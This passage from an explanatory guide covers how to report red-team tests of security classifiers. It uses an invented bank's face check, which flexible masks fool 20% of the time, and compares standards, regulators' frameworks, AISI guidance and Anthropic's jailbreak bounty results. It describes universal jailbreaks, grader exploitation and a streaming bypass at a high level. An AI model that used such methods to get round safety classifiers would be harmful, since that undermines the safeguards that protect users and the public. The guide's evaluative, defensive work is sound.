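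Part 3 of the 29119 series comes closest to prescribing a report. It covers test plans, test execution logs, reports of incidents that need investigation, and a completion report. The completion report's headings include the testing performed, deviations from the plan, factors that blocked progress, test measures and residual risks. The invented bank's completion report might look like this.

| Heading | The invented bank's entry |
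|---|---|
| Testing performed | 1,500 attempts on version 4.2 at a threshold of 0.80, with 150 of each attack type |
| Deviations from the plan | One flexible mask tore after six uses, and the testers made its last four attempts with a copy |
| Factors that blocked progress | The supplier refused access to the model |
| Test measures | 30 of 150 attempts with flexible masks succeeded, and none of the other 1,350 |
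| Residual risks | Flexible masks, injection attacks and phone models that nobody tested |

The bank would benefit from adopting this format. The heading on deviations is especially useful because testers must use it to report changes that readers would otherwise not hear about. But the series covers all kinds of software, and its headings don't settle questions specific to attacks. A completion report could give only the pooled success rate of 2% under "test measures" and still hide the problem with flexible masks. The series also allows organisations to claim "tailored" conformance if they justify leaving out some of the documentation, so a buyer should ask which kind of conformance a supplier is claiming.

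### The unfinished standard on red-teaming

A planned part of the same series, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 (*Artificial intelligence*, Part 7), deals with red-teaming. According to its published scope, it will cover terminology, risks and attack vectors, methods for planning and carrying out assessments, and procedures for documenting and reporting findings. It will apply to all types of AI system, so it will cover face checks and malware scanners.

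The Serbian standards institute's catalogue lists the project at stage 20.00 (registration of new work), dated 15 April 2025. The German institute's catalogue also lists the document as a project and assigns it to a joint working group of the ISO/IEC committees for AI and for software engineering. Neither entry provides a finished text that a vendor could conform to.

The introduction to TS 42119-2 describes Part 7 in the present tense, as a document that "provides" guidance, so readers can easily miss that it has not been published. TS 42119-2 offers both requirements and guidance, but the scope of Part 7 mentions only guidance. Even after publication, Part 7 may describe how to write a good report without requiring testers to write one.

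ISO/IEC is also preparing two related parts. The draft of Part 3 of its *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives guidance on verifying and validating AI systems by formal methods, simulation and evaluation. Part 8, now a working draft, will cover generative systems that answer text prompts with text. It will build on Part 7, include requirements, use red-teaming as one of its methods, and describe good documentation practice. Operators of language-model filters may therefore get a more specific standard than operators of face checks do.

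### The European standard ETSI EN 304 223

The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) is firmer about when to test. Its standard EN 304 223, published in late 2025, sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems. Woolslayer (2026), in *Europe’s New AI Security Standard*, explains that the standard mixes mandatory "shall" provisions with recommended "should" ones. Developers must test a system's security before releasing it, and operators are expected to test it again before deployment. Both must also publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities.

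The second round of testing matters most for the hypothetical bank, because the supplier can't test how its face check will behave in the bank's own app at the threshold the bank has chosen. The bank would therefore still need to test the face check, even if the supplier provided a test report.

The standard treats a major update as a new release for security purposes. If version 4.3 of the face check counted as a major update, it would need its own tests. Woolslayer also reports that the standard encourages using independent security testers with relevant expertise. This is not a requirement, so a supplier that used only its own staff could still conform.

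Woolslayer works for HackerOne, which sells red-teaming and vulnerability-reporting services, so he has a commercial interest in a broad reading of the standard. But he acknowledges that, although EU member states adopt it as a national standard, organisations have to follow it only if another rule or a contract requires it. He still expects it to influence audits and purchasing.

### The US bank regulator's framework

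The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. According to OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework helps examiners evaluate how banks use super intelligence (SI) in normal business. OCC uses the term for all the technologies that US law previously called artificial intelligence, and for their promise and potential, rather than only for machines that outthink people.

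The framework has sixteen components, grouped into six pillars. The assurance pillar concerns evidence that a bank's controls keep working, and includes testing, documentation, vendor risk, and internal audit and independent challenge. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists adversarial and red-team testing among the methods covered, along with tests judged by a language model. Some systems may warrant more frequent or thorough audit or independent challenge, particularly those that act autonomously, change quickly or have serious consequences.

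A system's technical sophistication matters less than what it is allowed to do. The OCC points out that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. The same reasoning applies to security classifiers, so a crude fraud detector that can release a blocked payment by itself deserves a harder test than an elaborate one that sends all its alerts to an analyst.

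The framework is also relevant to the invented bank's difficulty with its supplier. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the framework encourages banks to consider whether their contracts give them enough rights to monitor, test, restrict or terminate a vendor's system, and whether vendors must give notice of material changes.

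But according to a footnote, the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and other models come under guidance from April 2026, described in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). Most security classifiers are neither, so a US bank's malware scanner, fraud score and face check would usually fall under the April guidance. A filter built on a large language model, or an agent that decides when to release a blocked payment, would fall under the November framework.

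The April bulletin describes guidance on developing, validating and monitoring models, including those bought from vendors. It covers models that criminals have been trying to beat for years, but it doesn't mention red-teaming, which the regulator does name in its advice on the newest systems. A validator could do what the bulletin describes by comparing a fraud model's predictions with past outcomes, without trying any new kind of attack. An examiner could still raise red-teaming.

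Neither text creates enforceable requirements. According to Greenberg Traurig, the OCC tells examiners that banks are not expected to use the November framework for self-assessment, though the firm still advises banks to pay attention to it. The OCC goes further in the April bulletin, stating that it will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. A US vendor that calls its product "OCC compliant" is therefore claiming to comply with texts that impose no obligations and are addressed to banks rather than vendors.

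### The EU AI Act and the systems it leaves out

The EU AI Act is law, and its Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, attacks on confidentiality, and inputs designed to make the model err, which include evasion attacks. The article doesn't prescribe red-teaming, but a provider would struggle to show that its measures work without attacking the system in some way.

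Annex IV requires a provider's technical documentation to cover the system's version, testing procedures, test data, metrics for accuracy and robustness, cybersecurity measures, and limitations. The provider must also include test logs and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Requiring all reports makes it harder for a provider to keep only the best one. The documentation is for authorities and assessors, and customers have no general right to see it.

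Elsewhere, the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to carry out and document adversarial testing. Annex XI lists red-teaming as an example. These duties apply to the model, not to a separate classifier that a bank installs in front of it.

Many security classifiers fall outside the high-risk class altogether.

| System | Position under the Act |
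|---|---|
| Face, voice or fingerprint check that only confirms a person is who they claim to be | Annex III excludes it from the high-risk biometric systems |
| System for detecting financial fraud | Annex III excludes it from the high-risk systems that assess creditworthiness |
| Malware scanner, phishing filter or intrusion detector | Annex III has no category for it, and a recital states that components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure |

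The invented bank's face check compares each applicant with one identity document, so the exclusion for verification should cover it. That could change if the bank also used the software for a second purpose, such as estimating applicants' emotions, which would put the system in another of the Act's high-risk categories. A fraud detector whose output also affected people's credit scores would raise a similar problem. Both cases would need a lawyer's opinion, since each exclusion depends on the system's purpose, not its technology.

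These exclusions make sense if the aim is to protect people from being watched or unfairly refused credit, but they are less convincing as a judgement about security. When a face check accepts a mask, the victim may not be a customer of the bank, and later learns that someone has opened an account in their name. For the bank, DORA's testing rules are likely to matter more than the AI Act.

The Act's high-risk duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. A vendor that says in 2026 that its face check meets the Act's high-risk requirements is referring to duties that haven't begun and probably won't apply to it.

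### Which documents call for which parts of a report

The table shows whether each of the main documents requires, suggests or omits the elements that a reader needs in a red-team report. "Required" applies only to organisations that seek certification, claim to conform or fall within the law, depending on the document. "Suggested" means that the text is voluntary, and "absent" means that it doesn't name the element. The marks for the ISO/IEC documents are based on publicly available clauses and headings.

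| Report element | NIST AI RMF and Playbook | ISO/IEC 42001 | TS 42119-2 with 29119-3 | EU AI Act, Annex IV (high-risk systems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System and version tested | Absent | Absent | Required | Required |
| Test methods and conditions | Suggested | Required, as measures for verification and validation | Required | Required |
| Risks that nobody tested | Suggested | Absent | Required, as deviations and residual risks | Absent |
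| Testers' ties to the developers | Suggested | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Record of each attempt | Absent | Absent | Required, as an execution log | Required, as test logs |
| Success rate for each attack type | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| False positive rate at the same threshold | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent, though accuracy metrics are required |
| Margin of error | Suggested | Absent | Absent | Absent |
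| Limits on what the result shows | Suggested | Absent | Required, as residual risks | Required, as limitations in performance |

No document in the table calls for the success rate of each attack type or the false positive rate at the same threshold. A report without these rates can include everything the table lists and still not show the bank whether flexible masks fool the classifier.

This gap is defensible because these documents have to cover medical software, chatbots and recruitment tools as well as face checks, and a list of attack types would make no sense for most of those systems. ISO/IEC 30107-3 can define precise measures because it deals only with presentation attacks. The general documents help in deciding who is responsible and what records to keep, but the measures have to come from a standard for the particular kind of attack, where one exists. For phishing filters and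 malware scanners, the bank would have to write its own definitions into the test plan.

### What a claim of alignment shows

The invented supplier's brochure could truthfully describe its face check as "aligned with the NIST AI RMF, certified to ISO/IEC 42001 and compliant with the EU AI Act" even if the check accepted 20% of flexible masks.

NIST doesn't certify anyone against its framework, so "aligned" is the supplier's own description of itself. Organisations may choose among the framework's outcomes, so a supplier could call itself aligned after writing an AI policy and listing its systems, without having looked at Measure 2.7. The claim is informative only when the supplier names the outcomes it has worked on and shows evidence that the bank can check, such as the results of evaluating version 4.2 under Measure 2.7.

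"Certified to ISO/IEC 42001" is a stronger claim because an outside body has examined the supplier. But it is wrong to describe the face check this way, since the certificate belongs to an organisation. The bank should ask for the certificate, its scope and the statement of applicability, and then for the criteria the supplier uses under the control on verification and validation. If a supplier says it is "aligned with" ISO/IEC 42001 but has no certificate, the bank has only the supplier's word for it.

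"Compliant with the EU AI Act" may mean very little for a system outside the high-risk class. The bank should ask which obligations the supplier thinks it has. If the supplier says that none of the high-risk duties apply, its claim of compliance is no evidence about security. Claims of compliance with unfinished documents deserve even less trust. While TS 42119-7 is still a project, a supplier can at most say that it has followed a draft, and it should give the draft's date.

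These claims are weak evidence of security, but they tell the bank what records the supplier ought to have. A supplier that can't produce those records has either exaggerated or stopped following its own processes. The bank can also make a voluntary document binding by naming it in the contract. For each new version of the face check, it could require a test plan, an execution log and a completion report in the format of ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-3. It could also require the section on test measures to include the success rate for each attack type and the false positive rate at the same threshold.

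## What should the final report contain?

The final report should state a claim about the classifier, give the evidence, explain why the evidence supports the claim, and say what would prove the claim wrong. If a report gives only the number of attempts and the percentage blocked, readers have to infer the claim themselves, and many will infer a stronger one than the tests support.

Safety engineers call this kind of document a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a UK Ministry of Defence standard in defining a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

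The invented bank tested the claim that version 4.2 of its face check resists false faces shown to the phone's camera. Flexible masks got through in 30 of 150 attempts, so the claim is false as written. The other nine attack types never succeeded in the fixed attempts, so the bank could make a weaker claim about those nine. To do so, it has to assume that the testers' photographs and masks were about as good as a fraudster's, and that customers' phones behave like the one model tested. A better paper mask or a poorer camera could make the weaker claim false even if the testers counted everything correctly. If the report states these assumptions, the bank's auditors can challenge them.

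### The AI Security Institute's five steps

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) sets out ordered steps for building such an argument. The steps are for developers of advanced AI models who want to show that their safeguards prevent misuse. The right-hand column applies them to the invented bank.

| Step | What the developer does | At the invented bank |
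|---|---|---|
| 1. State the requirements | Says what the safeguards must prevent, by whom, and on what assumptions | The check must reject a fraudster who shows the camera a false face and can spend €500 on it |
| 2. Plan the safeguards | Lists those that block harmful behaviour, those that keep attackers out altogether, and those that keep the others working | The face check, the lock after three failed tries, and the monthly trials of new masks |
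| 3. Document the evidence | Gathers results from red-teaming, fixed test sets and automated attacks, with third parties collecting or assessing them | The 1,500 fixed attempts, the adaptive exercise and the trial with genuine applicants |
| 4. Plan regular reassessment | Says how it will find out whether the safeguards still work | A full retest within six months |
| 5. Decide whether this is enough | Writes a justification and, ideally, shows it to outsiders for criticism | The bank's decision about version 4.2 |

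The first step matters because it turns a rule for users into a claim about the system that testers can try to refute. In AISI's example, a usage policy that forbids people to carry out cyber attacks with a model becomes a requirement that the safeguards must prevent them from doing so. Similarly, the bank's terms and conditions probably forbid customers to impersonate anyone, but auditors can't learn from them whether the face check works.

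The AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a short template of questions for developers to answer during the assessment. A template helps readers because a blank answer is easier to notice than a missing paragraph. But the developer fills it in and, under the fifth step, also decides whether its own evidence is good enough. The steps set no minimum level of resistance to attack.

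### Linking red-team results to a decision

The AI Security Institute (AISI) took up that problem in May 2025. Its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* discusses which measures of a safeguard developers should use and what thresholds they should set. It introduces a worked example, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at AISI. In the example, a hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The developer wants to show that, with the safeguards, the assistant doesn't raise the expected harm above a set threshold.

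Experts first write a representative set of harmful requests. Each tester then tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, and the developer records how many requests the tester has got through after each period of work. The result is an estimate of how much time the safeguards cost an attacker. If a person could make *Q* useful requests a week without safeguards, and evading the safeguards for *r* requests takes an extra *E*(*r*) weeks, then

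time needed with safeguards = *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)

The developer next estimates how many people would persist for that long. As an invented example, suppose that 20 people a year attempt something that does €1 million of damage if it works, and that anyone who puts in the full time has a 10% chance of success.

| Situation | Time needed | Share who persist | Expected successes a year | Expected harm a year |
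|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 50 weeks | 2% | 0.04 | €40,000 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 weeks | 50% | 1 | €1,000,000 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 10 + 20 = 30 weeks | 5% | 0.1 | €100,000 |

The guarded assistant adds €60,000 of expected harm a year, so a developer with a threshold of €80,000 would release it. If the share of people who would persist for 30 weeks were 10% instead of 5%, the assistant would add €160,000 and the developer would not release it. The red team can measure the 20 extra weeks, but experts have to estimate the share of people who would persist. Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It may be most useful for showing which guess the decision depends on.

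The safety case arranges the supporting claims in a tree. One claim is that the testers are more competent than the novices they stand in for. The evidence for it is how the developer hired the testers, what it paid them for a success, and that they hold no shares in the company. Another claim is that the developer will go on red-teaming after release and correct any dangerous weakness within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden arrival of a method that defeats every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold.

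### What carries over to malware, fraud and biometrics

The tree of claims and the practice of testing some defences separately both apply to any security classifier. Account bans would constantly interrupt a red team, so Clymer and colleagues let the testers continue, tell them when the system would have banned them, and add the time a real attacker would need to get a new account, which a second team measures. The invented bank switched off its three-attempt lock for the same reason. It could record when the lock would have been triggered and test separately how quickly a fraudster could return with another phone.

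The argument from delay applies poorly to security classifiers. It depends on the attacker needing many answers over weeks, and Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their case is hard to make when a few requests can do serious harm. Malware may need to pass a scanner only once, and a fraudster needs only one approved payment or one accepted mask. A month to respond is also too long for a bank, since a gang with a working mask could open accounts the same afternoon.

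The advice on choosing attacks also needs some adapting. Where there are many routes to harm, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing requests that are especially easy or close to innocent ones. They reason that a safeguard that stops those will probably stop the rest. For a face check, the attack closest to an innocent input is the most lifelike mask a fraudster can afford. Passing a test with printed photographs, the easiest objects to make, doesn't show that the check will probably stop other attacks.

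For fraud, the bank can compare an attack's cost with its expected gain in money, and it knows its losses much better than anyone knows how long a novice would persist. An account is worth €2,000, so a fraudster with a 49% chance of getting in before the lock closes has an expected gain of about €980, compared with €500 for the mask. If the bank lets new accounts pay out no more than €200 in their first two months, the expected gain falls to about €98. That should deter anyone who would buy the mask only for this bank, but a fraudster who has already bought it to use at the other nine banks loses little by trying here too.

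### The contents in order

A complete report has twelve parts, and each prevents a particular mistake.

1. The claim, and the decision that depends on it. Without them, readers apply the result to whatever question they had in mind. The report should also give the pass mark and the date when the organisation set it, because a bank that has already seen a 20% success rate may persuade itself that 20% is acceptable.
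2. The exact version and threshold. These stop a reader from combining the security of one version with the convenience of another.
3. The scope and exclusions. If the bank's report said nothing about injection attacks, many readers would assume that the testers had tried them.
4. The testers and their interests. The word "independent" can conceal who chose the testers, who paid them and who could suppress the result.
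5. The methods, by class. A reader needs to know whether "masks" means paper or silicone, what they cost, and whether the testers could redesign them after a failure. Otherwise a weak attack looks like a strong defence.
6. The attempts and the effort. Without them, a list of successes gives no rate. In a pilot evaluation of chatbot applications, NIST (2025) asked each red-teamer how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, and how much effort it took on a scale from 1 to 5. The answers are subjective, but they include the failures.
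7. The results for each attack type, with the false positive rate. These prevent a good average from hiding a weak spot, and a system that blocks everyone from looking secure. In the same pilot, NIST counted a chatbot as failing if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content.
8. An explanation of each kind of failure, with guesses marked as guesses. A supplier who wrongly blames the camera will fix the camera.
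9. The fixes, and the result of retesting them. Readers easily mistake a promised repair for a finished one. The retest should use new objects as well as the old ones, and measure the false positive rate again.
10. The remaining risk, and who has accepted it. A report that ends with a list of repairs suggests that nothing else is wrong.
11. An expiry date, and the events that would bring it forward. Without a date, a vendor can quote the result for years. The AI Security Institute counts the discovery of new ways round safeguards among the developments that can call for another test.
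12. The signatories. The lead tester should sign for the facts, and someone with the power to withdraw the classifier should sign for the decision. If only the tester signs, nobody has agreed to act on the findings.

### The invented bank's one-page summary

The bank puts the following page at the front of its report. It took its pass mark from the FIDO Alliance's 7% limit for any one attack type. All the results are invented for this example.

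| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version 4.2 resists false faces shown to the phone's camera. The tests refute this for flexible masks |
| Decision | The bank set a pass mark before testing: no attack type may succeed in more than 7% of attempts. Version 4.2 fails. Until a later version passes, new accounts can pay out at most €200 in their first two months |
| Configuration | Version 4.2, threshold 0.80, one phone model, lock after three tries switched off |
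| Scope | From the camera to the automated decision. Nobody tested injection attacks, other phones or staff review |
| Testers | Three people from an outside firm. The bank chose the firm, pays it a fixed fee and gives it other work. The supplier refused access to the model |
| Methods | Ten types of photograph, video, mask and disguise, at up to €500 an object, then a separate adaptive exercise |
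| Effort | 1,500 fixed attempts in six weeks, with 15 objects or disguises of each type used ten times each, and 300 adaptive submissions in three weeks |
| Results, fixed attempts | Flexible masks: 30 of 150 (20%), from 6 of the 15 masks, with a cautious 95% range of 7% to 45%. Each of the other nine types: 0 of 150, with a cautious upper limit of 18% |
| Results, adaptive exercise | A replayed video first got through on submission 212, and the same method worked in 11 of the remaining 88 |
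| Genuine applicants rejected | 30 of 1,000 (3%) at the same threshold |
| Explanation | The check judged some masks to be live faces, for reasons unknown. The testers suspect that it recognises screens, but the supplier hasn't confirmed this |
| Fixes | None yet. The supplier has promised version 4.3, which nobody has tested |
| Remaining risk | Flexible masks, adapted videos and everything outside the scope. The payment limit is also untested. The head of fraud accepts these risks until the expiry date |
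| Expiry | 31 December 2026, or earlier if the version or threshold changes or a monthly trial succeeds |
| Signed | The lead tester, for the facts. The head of fraud, for the decision |

For the other nine types, the page says only that the bank found no breach in the fixed attempts. The bank can't claim that these types meet the 7% pass mark, because with only 15 objects of each type, the cautious upper limit is 18%. The adaptive exercise supports this caution, since replayed videos succeeded there after failing in all 150 fixed attempts.

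### A misleading summary of the same data

The supplier could describe the same tests like this:

> Independent security experts attacked our face check 1,500 times using ten methods, including deepfakes and realistic masks. It blocked 98% of attacks and accepted 97% of genuine customers. Version 4.3 will be even stronger.

The test results in it are correct, because the check stopped 1,470 of the 1,500 fixed attempts. The table marks what is missing.

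| Phrase | What is missing |
|---|---|
| "Independent security experts" | The bank chose and paid them, and the supplier itself refused them access to the model |
| "1,500 times" | The testers used only 15 objects of each type, and the supplier left out the adaptive exercise, in which replayed videos got through |
| "Including deepfakes" | The testers played them on a screen and never fed one in behind the camera |
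| "Blocked 98% of attacks" | One type succeeded in 20% of attempts, nearly three times the pass mark |
| "97% of genuine customers passed" | The version and threshold. The figure is right for this test, but a reader can't tell |
| "Version 4.3 will be stronger still" | Any test of version 4.3 |
| No phrase at all | The remaining risk, the expiry date and the name of anyone responsible |

A reader who has only a summary of the report can ask for the highest success rate of any one attack type, which is the quickest way to find out whether the summary is misleading.

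### How published reports have compared

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) reviewed six red-teaming exercises on early generative AI systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. It found no standard for what to disclose. Only three exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and only one of those led to a published set of all the attacks, 38,961 in total. Organisations usually gave the cost of exercises that used crowdworkers, but not of those that used experts. Some testers with little time kept returning to whatever was easiest to attack, so their successes are weak evidence about the harder risks.

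Two later reports from Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) and its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), disclose much more. Both concern classifiers that monitor conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In both evaluations, testers sought a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most or all questions in a field. An automated grader compared each answer with answers from a model without safeguards.

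| Item | Sharma and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues, final system |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 405 invited, about 183 active, through a bounty programme | Outsiders in a bounty programme, number not given |
| Effort | About 4,720 hours, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417 | About 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts |
| Success criterion | At least half the detail of an unguarded model on all ten questions | The same level of detail on all eight questions, or on more than five for a "high-risk vulnerability" |
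| Result | No universal jailbreak in 113 reports, though nine answered more than six questions | No universal jailbreak, and one high-risk vulnerability, found after 30 hours |
| Traffic refused by the same system | About 44% | 0.05% |

The 2025 report describes testing effort well. Its title refers to thousands of hours and its summary to "over 3,000", which is close to the bottom of the estimated range, and the text explains how the researchers estimated the hours from usage logs and testers' own accounts. The report also gives the $95,000 total paid in bounties and acknowledges that testers could collect once they reached half the detail, which gave them little reason to look for anything worse.

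A hurried reader of the 2025 report would misunderstand the refusal rate. The summary also mentions a rise of only 0.38 percentage points in refusals, but that figure belongs to later classifiers, which followed different rules, covered only chemical weapons and were tested only against automated attacks. The prototype that people attacked for thousands of hours refused almost half of ordinary traffic. The report includes all of this, but in separate places.

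The 2026 report shows how much the difference can matter. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the 2025 design, with a threshold that refused only 0.073% of real traffic, and tested it in a similar bounty programme. Testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, including four that produced answers to every question. The questions and the amount of testing also differed, so the threshold may not explain the whole change, but the 2025 result did not hold at a usable refusal rate.

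The successor gives the security result and the refusal rate for the same system, which is a real improvement. The 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic and includes any requests that the classifier was right to refuse. But the report's claim that the final system is the most robust of the four it tested rests on very few findings. An earlier two-stage system had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. If the final system were no better, testers would expect λ = 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, and if findings occur independently,

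chance of finding one or none = (1 + λ) × *e*^(−λ) ≈ 48%

So the single finding is weak evidence that the final system is more robust than the two-stage one. It is somewhat better evidence of progress over the 2025 design, for which the same calculation gives about 12%. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems, which makes the comparison with the older designs less direct.

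According to a footnote, nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but expert testers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. This finding matters more than the rates, and the same could be true of the final system. Cunningham and colleagues thank the UK and US government institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for red-teaming various versions, but do not give their separate results.

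A footnote in the 2025 report describes a submission that appeared to be a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending text to the user for up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier had flagged the exchange, so they didn't count it against the classifier. That is fair if the claim is about the classifier, but a customer who cares about the whole service would count it as a failure. The researchers also judged that the most successful submissions had mainly exploited the grader, by producing answers that scored better than they deserved. A report needs its eighth part for explanations like these, because the counts alone would have suggested a different repair.

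Neither result transfers easily to problems like the invented bank's. To connect their findings with real harm, Sharma and colleagues imagined a process with many steps and a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every one is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, whereas a fraudster at a face check has only one step to get through.

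In both exercises, outsiders attacked the classifiers, but Anthropic built them, wrote the success criterion, ran the grader and published the results. Cunningham and colleagues call regular red-teaming essential but give no expiry date for their own result.

### Three versions of the report

The report should have three versions because different readers need different amounts of detail. The full version is for the people who must fix the system or check the argument, which at the invented bank means its security staff, its auditors and the supplier. The customers' version is for other organisations that use the classifier or might buy it, in this case the other nine banks. The public version is for everyone else, including account holders.

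| Content | Full version | Customers' version | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim, version, threshold, scope and expiry date | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Testers' interests | Yes | Yes | Yes, without individuals' names |
| Counts and rates for each attack type, and false positives | Yes | Yes | Yes, once the supplier has had 30 days to warn the other banks |
| Explanations of failures | In detail | Enough to judge their own exposure | By class only |
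| Individual attempts, scores and near misses | Yes | No | No |
| How the testers made the objects | By reference to the restricted store | No | No |
| Volunteers' names and recordings | By reference to the restricted store | No | No |

The supplier's copy of the full version leaves out the construction notes for the masks that the bank is saving for the retest.

The customers' version has to explain how far the result applies to someone else's system. CDT (2024), a US digital-rights organisation, made a similar point in comments to NIST on advanced AI models. It said a developer's tests of its safeguards may not apply to products that other companies build on the model, and it wanted developers to tell those companies how uncertain this is. Another bank may run version 4.2 at a threshold of 0.75, where more masks would get through. The customers' version should tell that bank to repeat the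 test rather than reuse the 20% figure.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models also calls for different disclosures to different audiences. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code keep documentation for every model and share information with the EU's AI Office and with firms that build on the model, while protecting confidential material. They publish high-level summaries of their safety reports when necessary to reduce risks.

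Every shortened version should show where the author has removed something and why. The questions Feffer and colleagues propose include who will see each report, when, and what justifies withholding or delaying any details. If the public version omitted the row on flexible masks without a note, a reader would take the remaining nine zeros for the whole result.

### Do detailed reports help attackers?

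Detailed reports can help attackers, and the bank's public version does so to some extent. Fraudsters can learn from it that flexible masks work better than the alternatives, which might save them from having to find this out themselves. The danger is greatest while the weakness is unrepaired and other banks use the same check. Sharma and colleagues leave out parts of their training method for a similar reason.

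The objection is a good reason to withhold construction notes, near misses and recordings, and to delay naming the attack type, but not to withhold the success rate. During the 30 days, the bank can report that one unnamed type succeeded in 20% of attempts, much as NIST published error rates for attack types it didn't describe. This tells customers that the check missed its pass mark. It also reveals to fraudsters that some method works, but they probably assumed that already.

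The security objection also does not apply to most of what misleading summaries leave out. A fraudster gains almost nothing from knowing who paid the testers, how many masks they used, how many genuine applicants the check rejected or when the result expires. A vendor that cites security as a reason to withhold these facts should have to explain how an attacker could use them.

Withholding the weakness is also risky, because a fraudster with a phone and a mask can test the check himself, one application at a time, while the other nine banks may not learn of the weakness until they lose money. The bank therefore names flexible masks when the 30 days are over, even if version 4.3 isn't ready.
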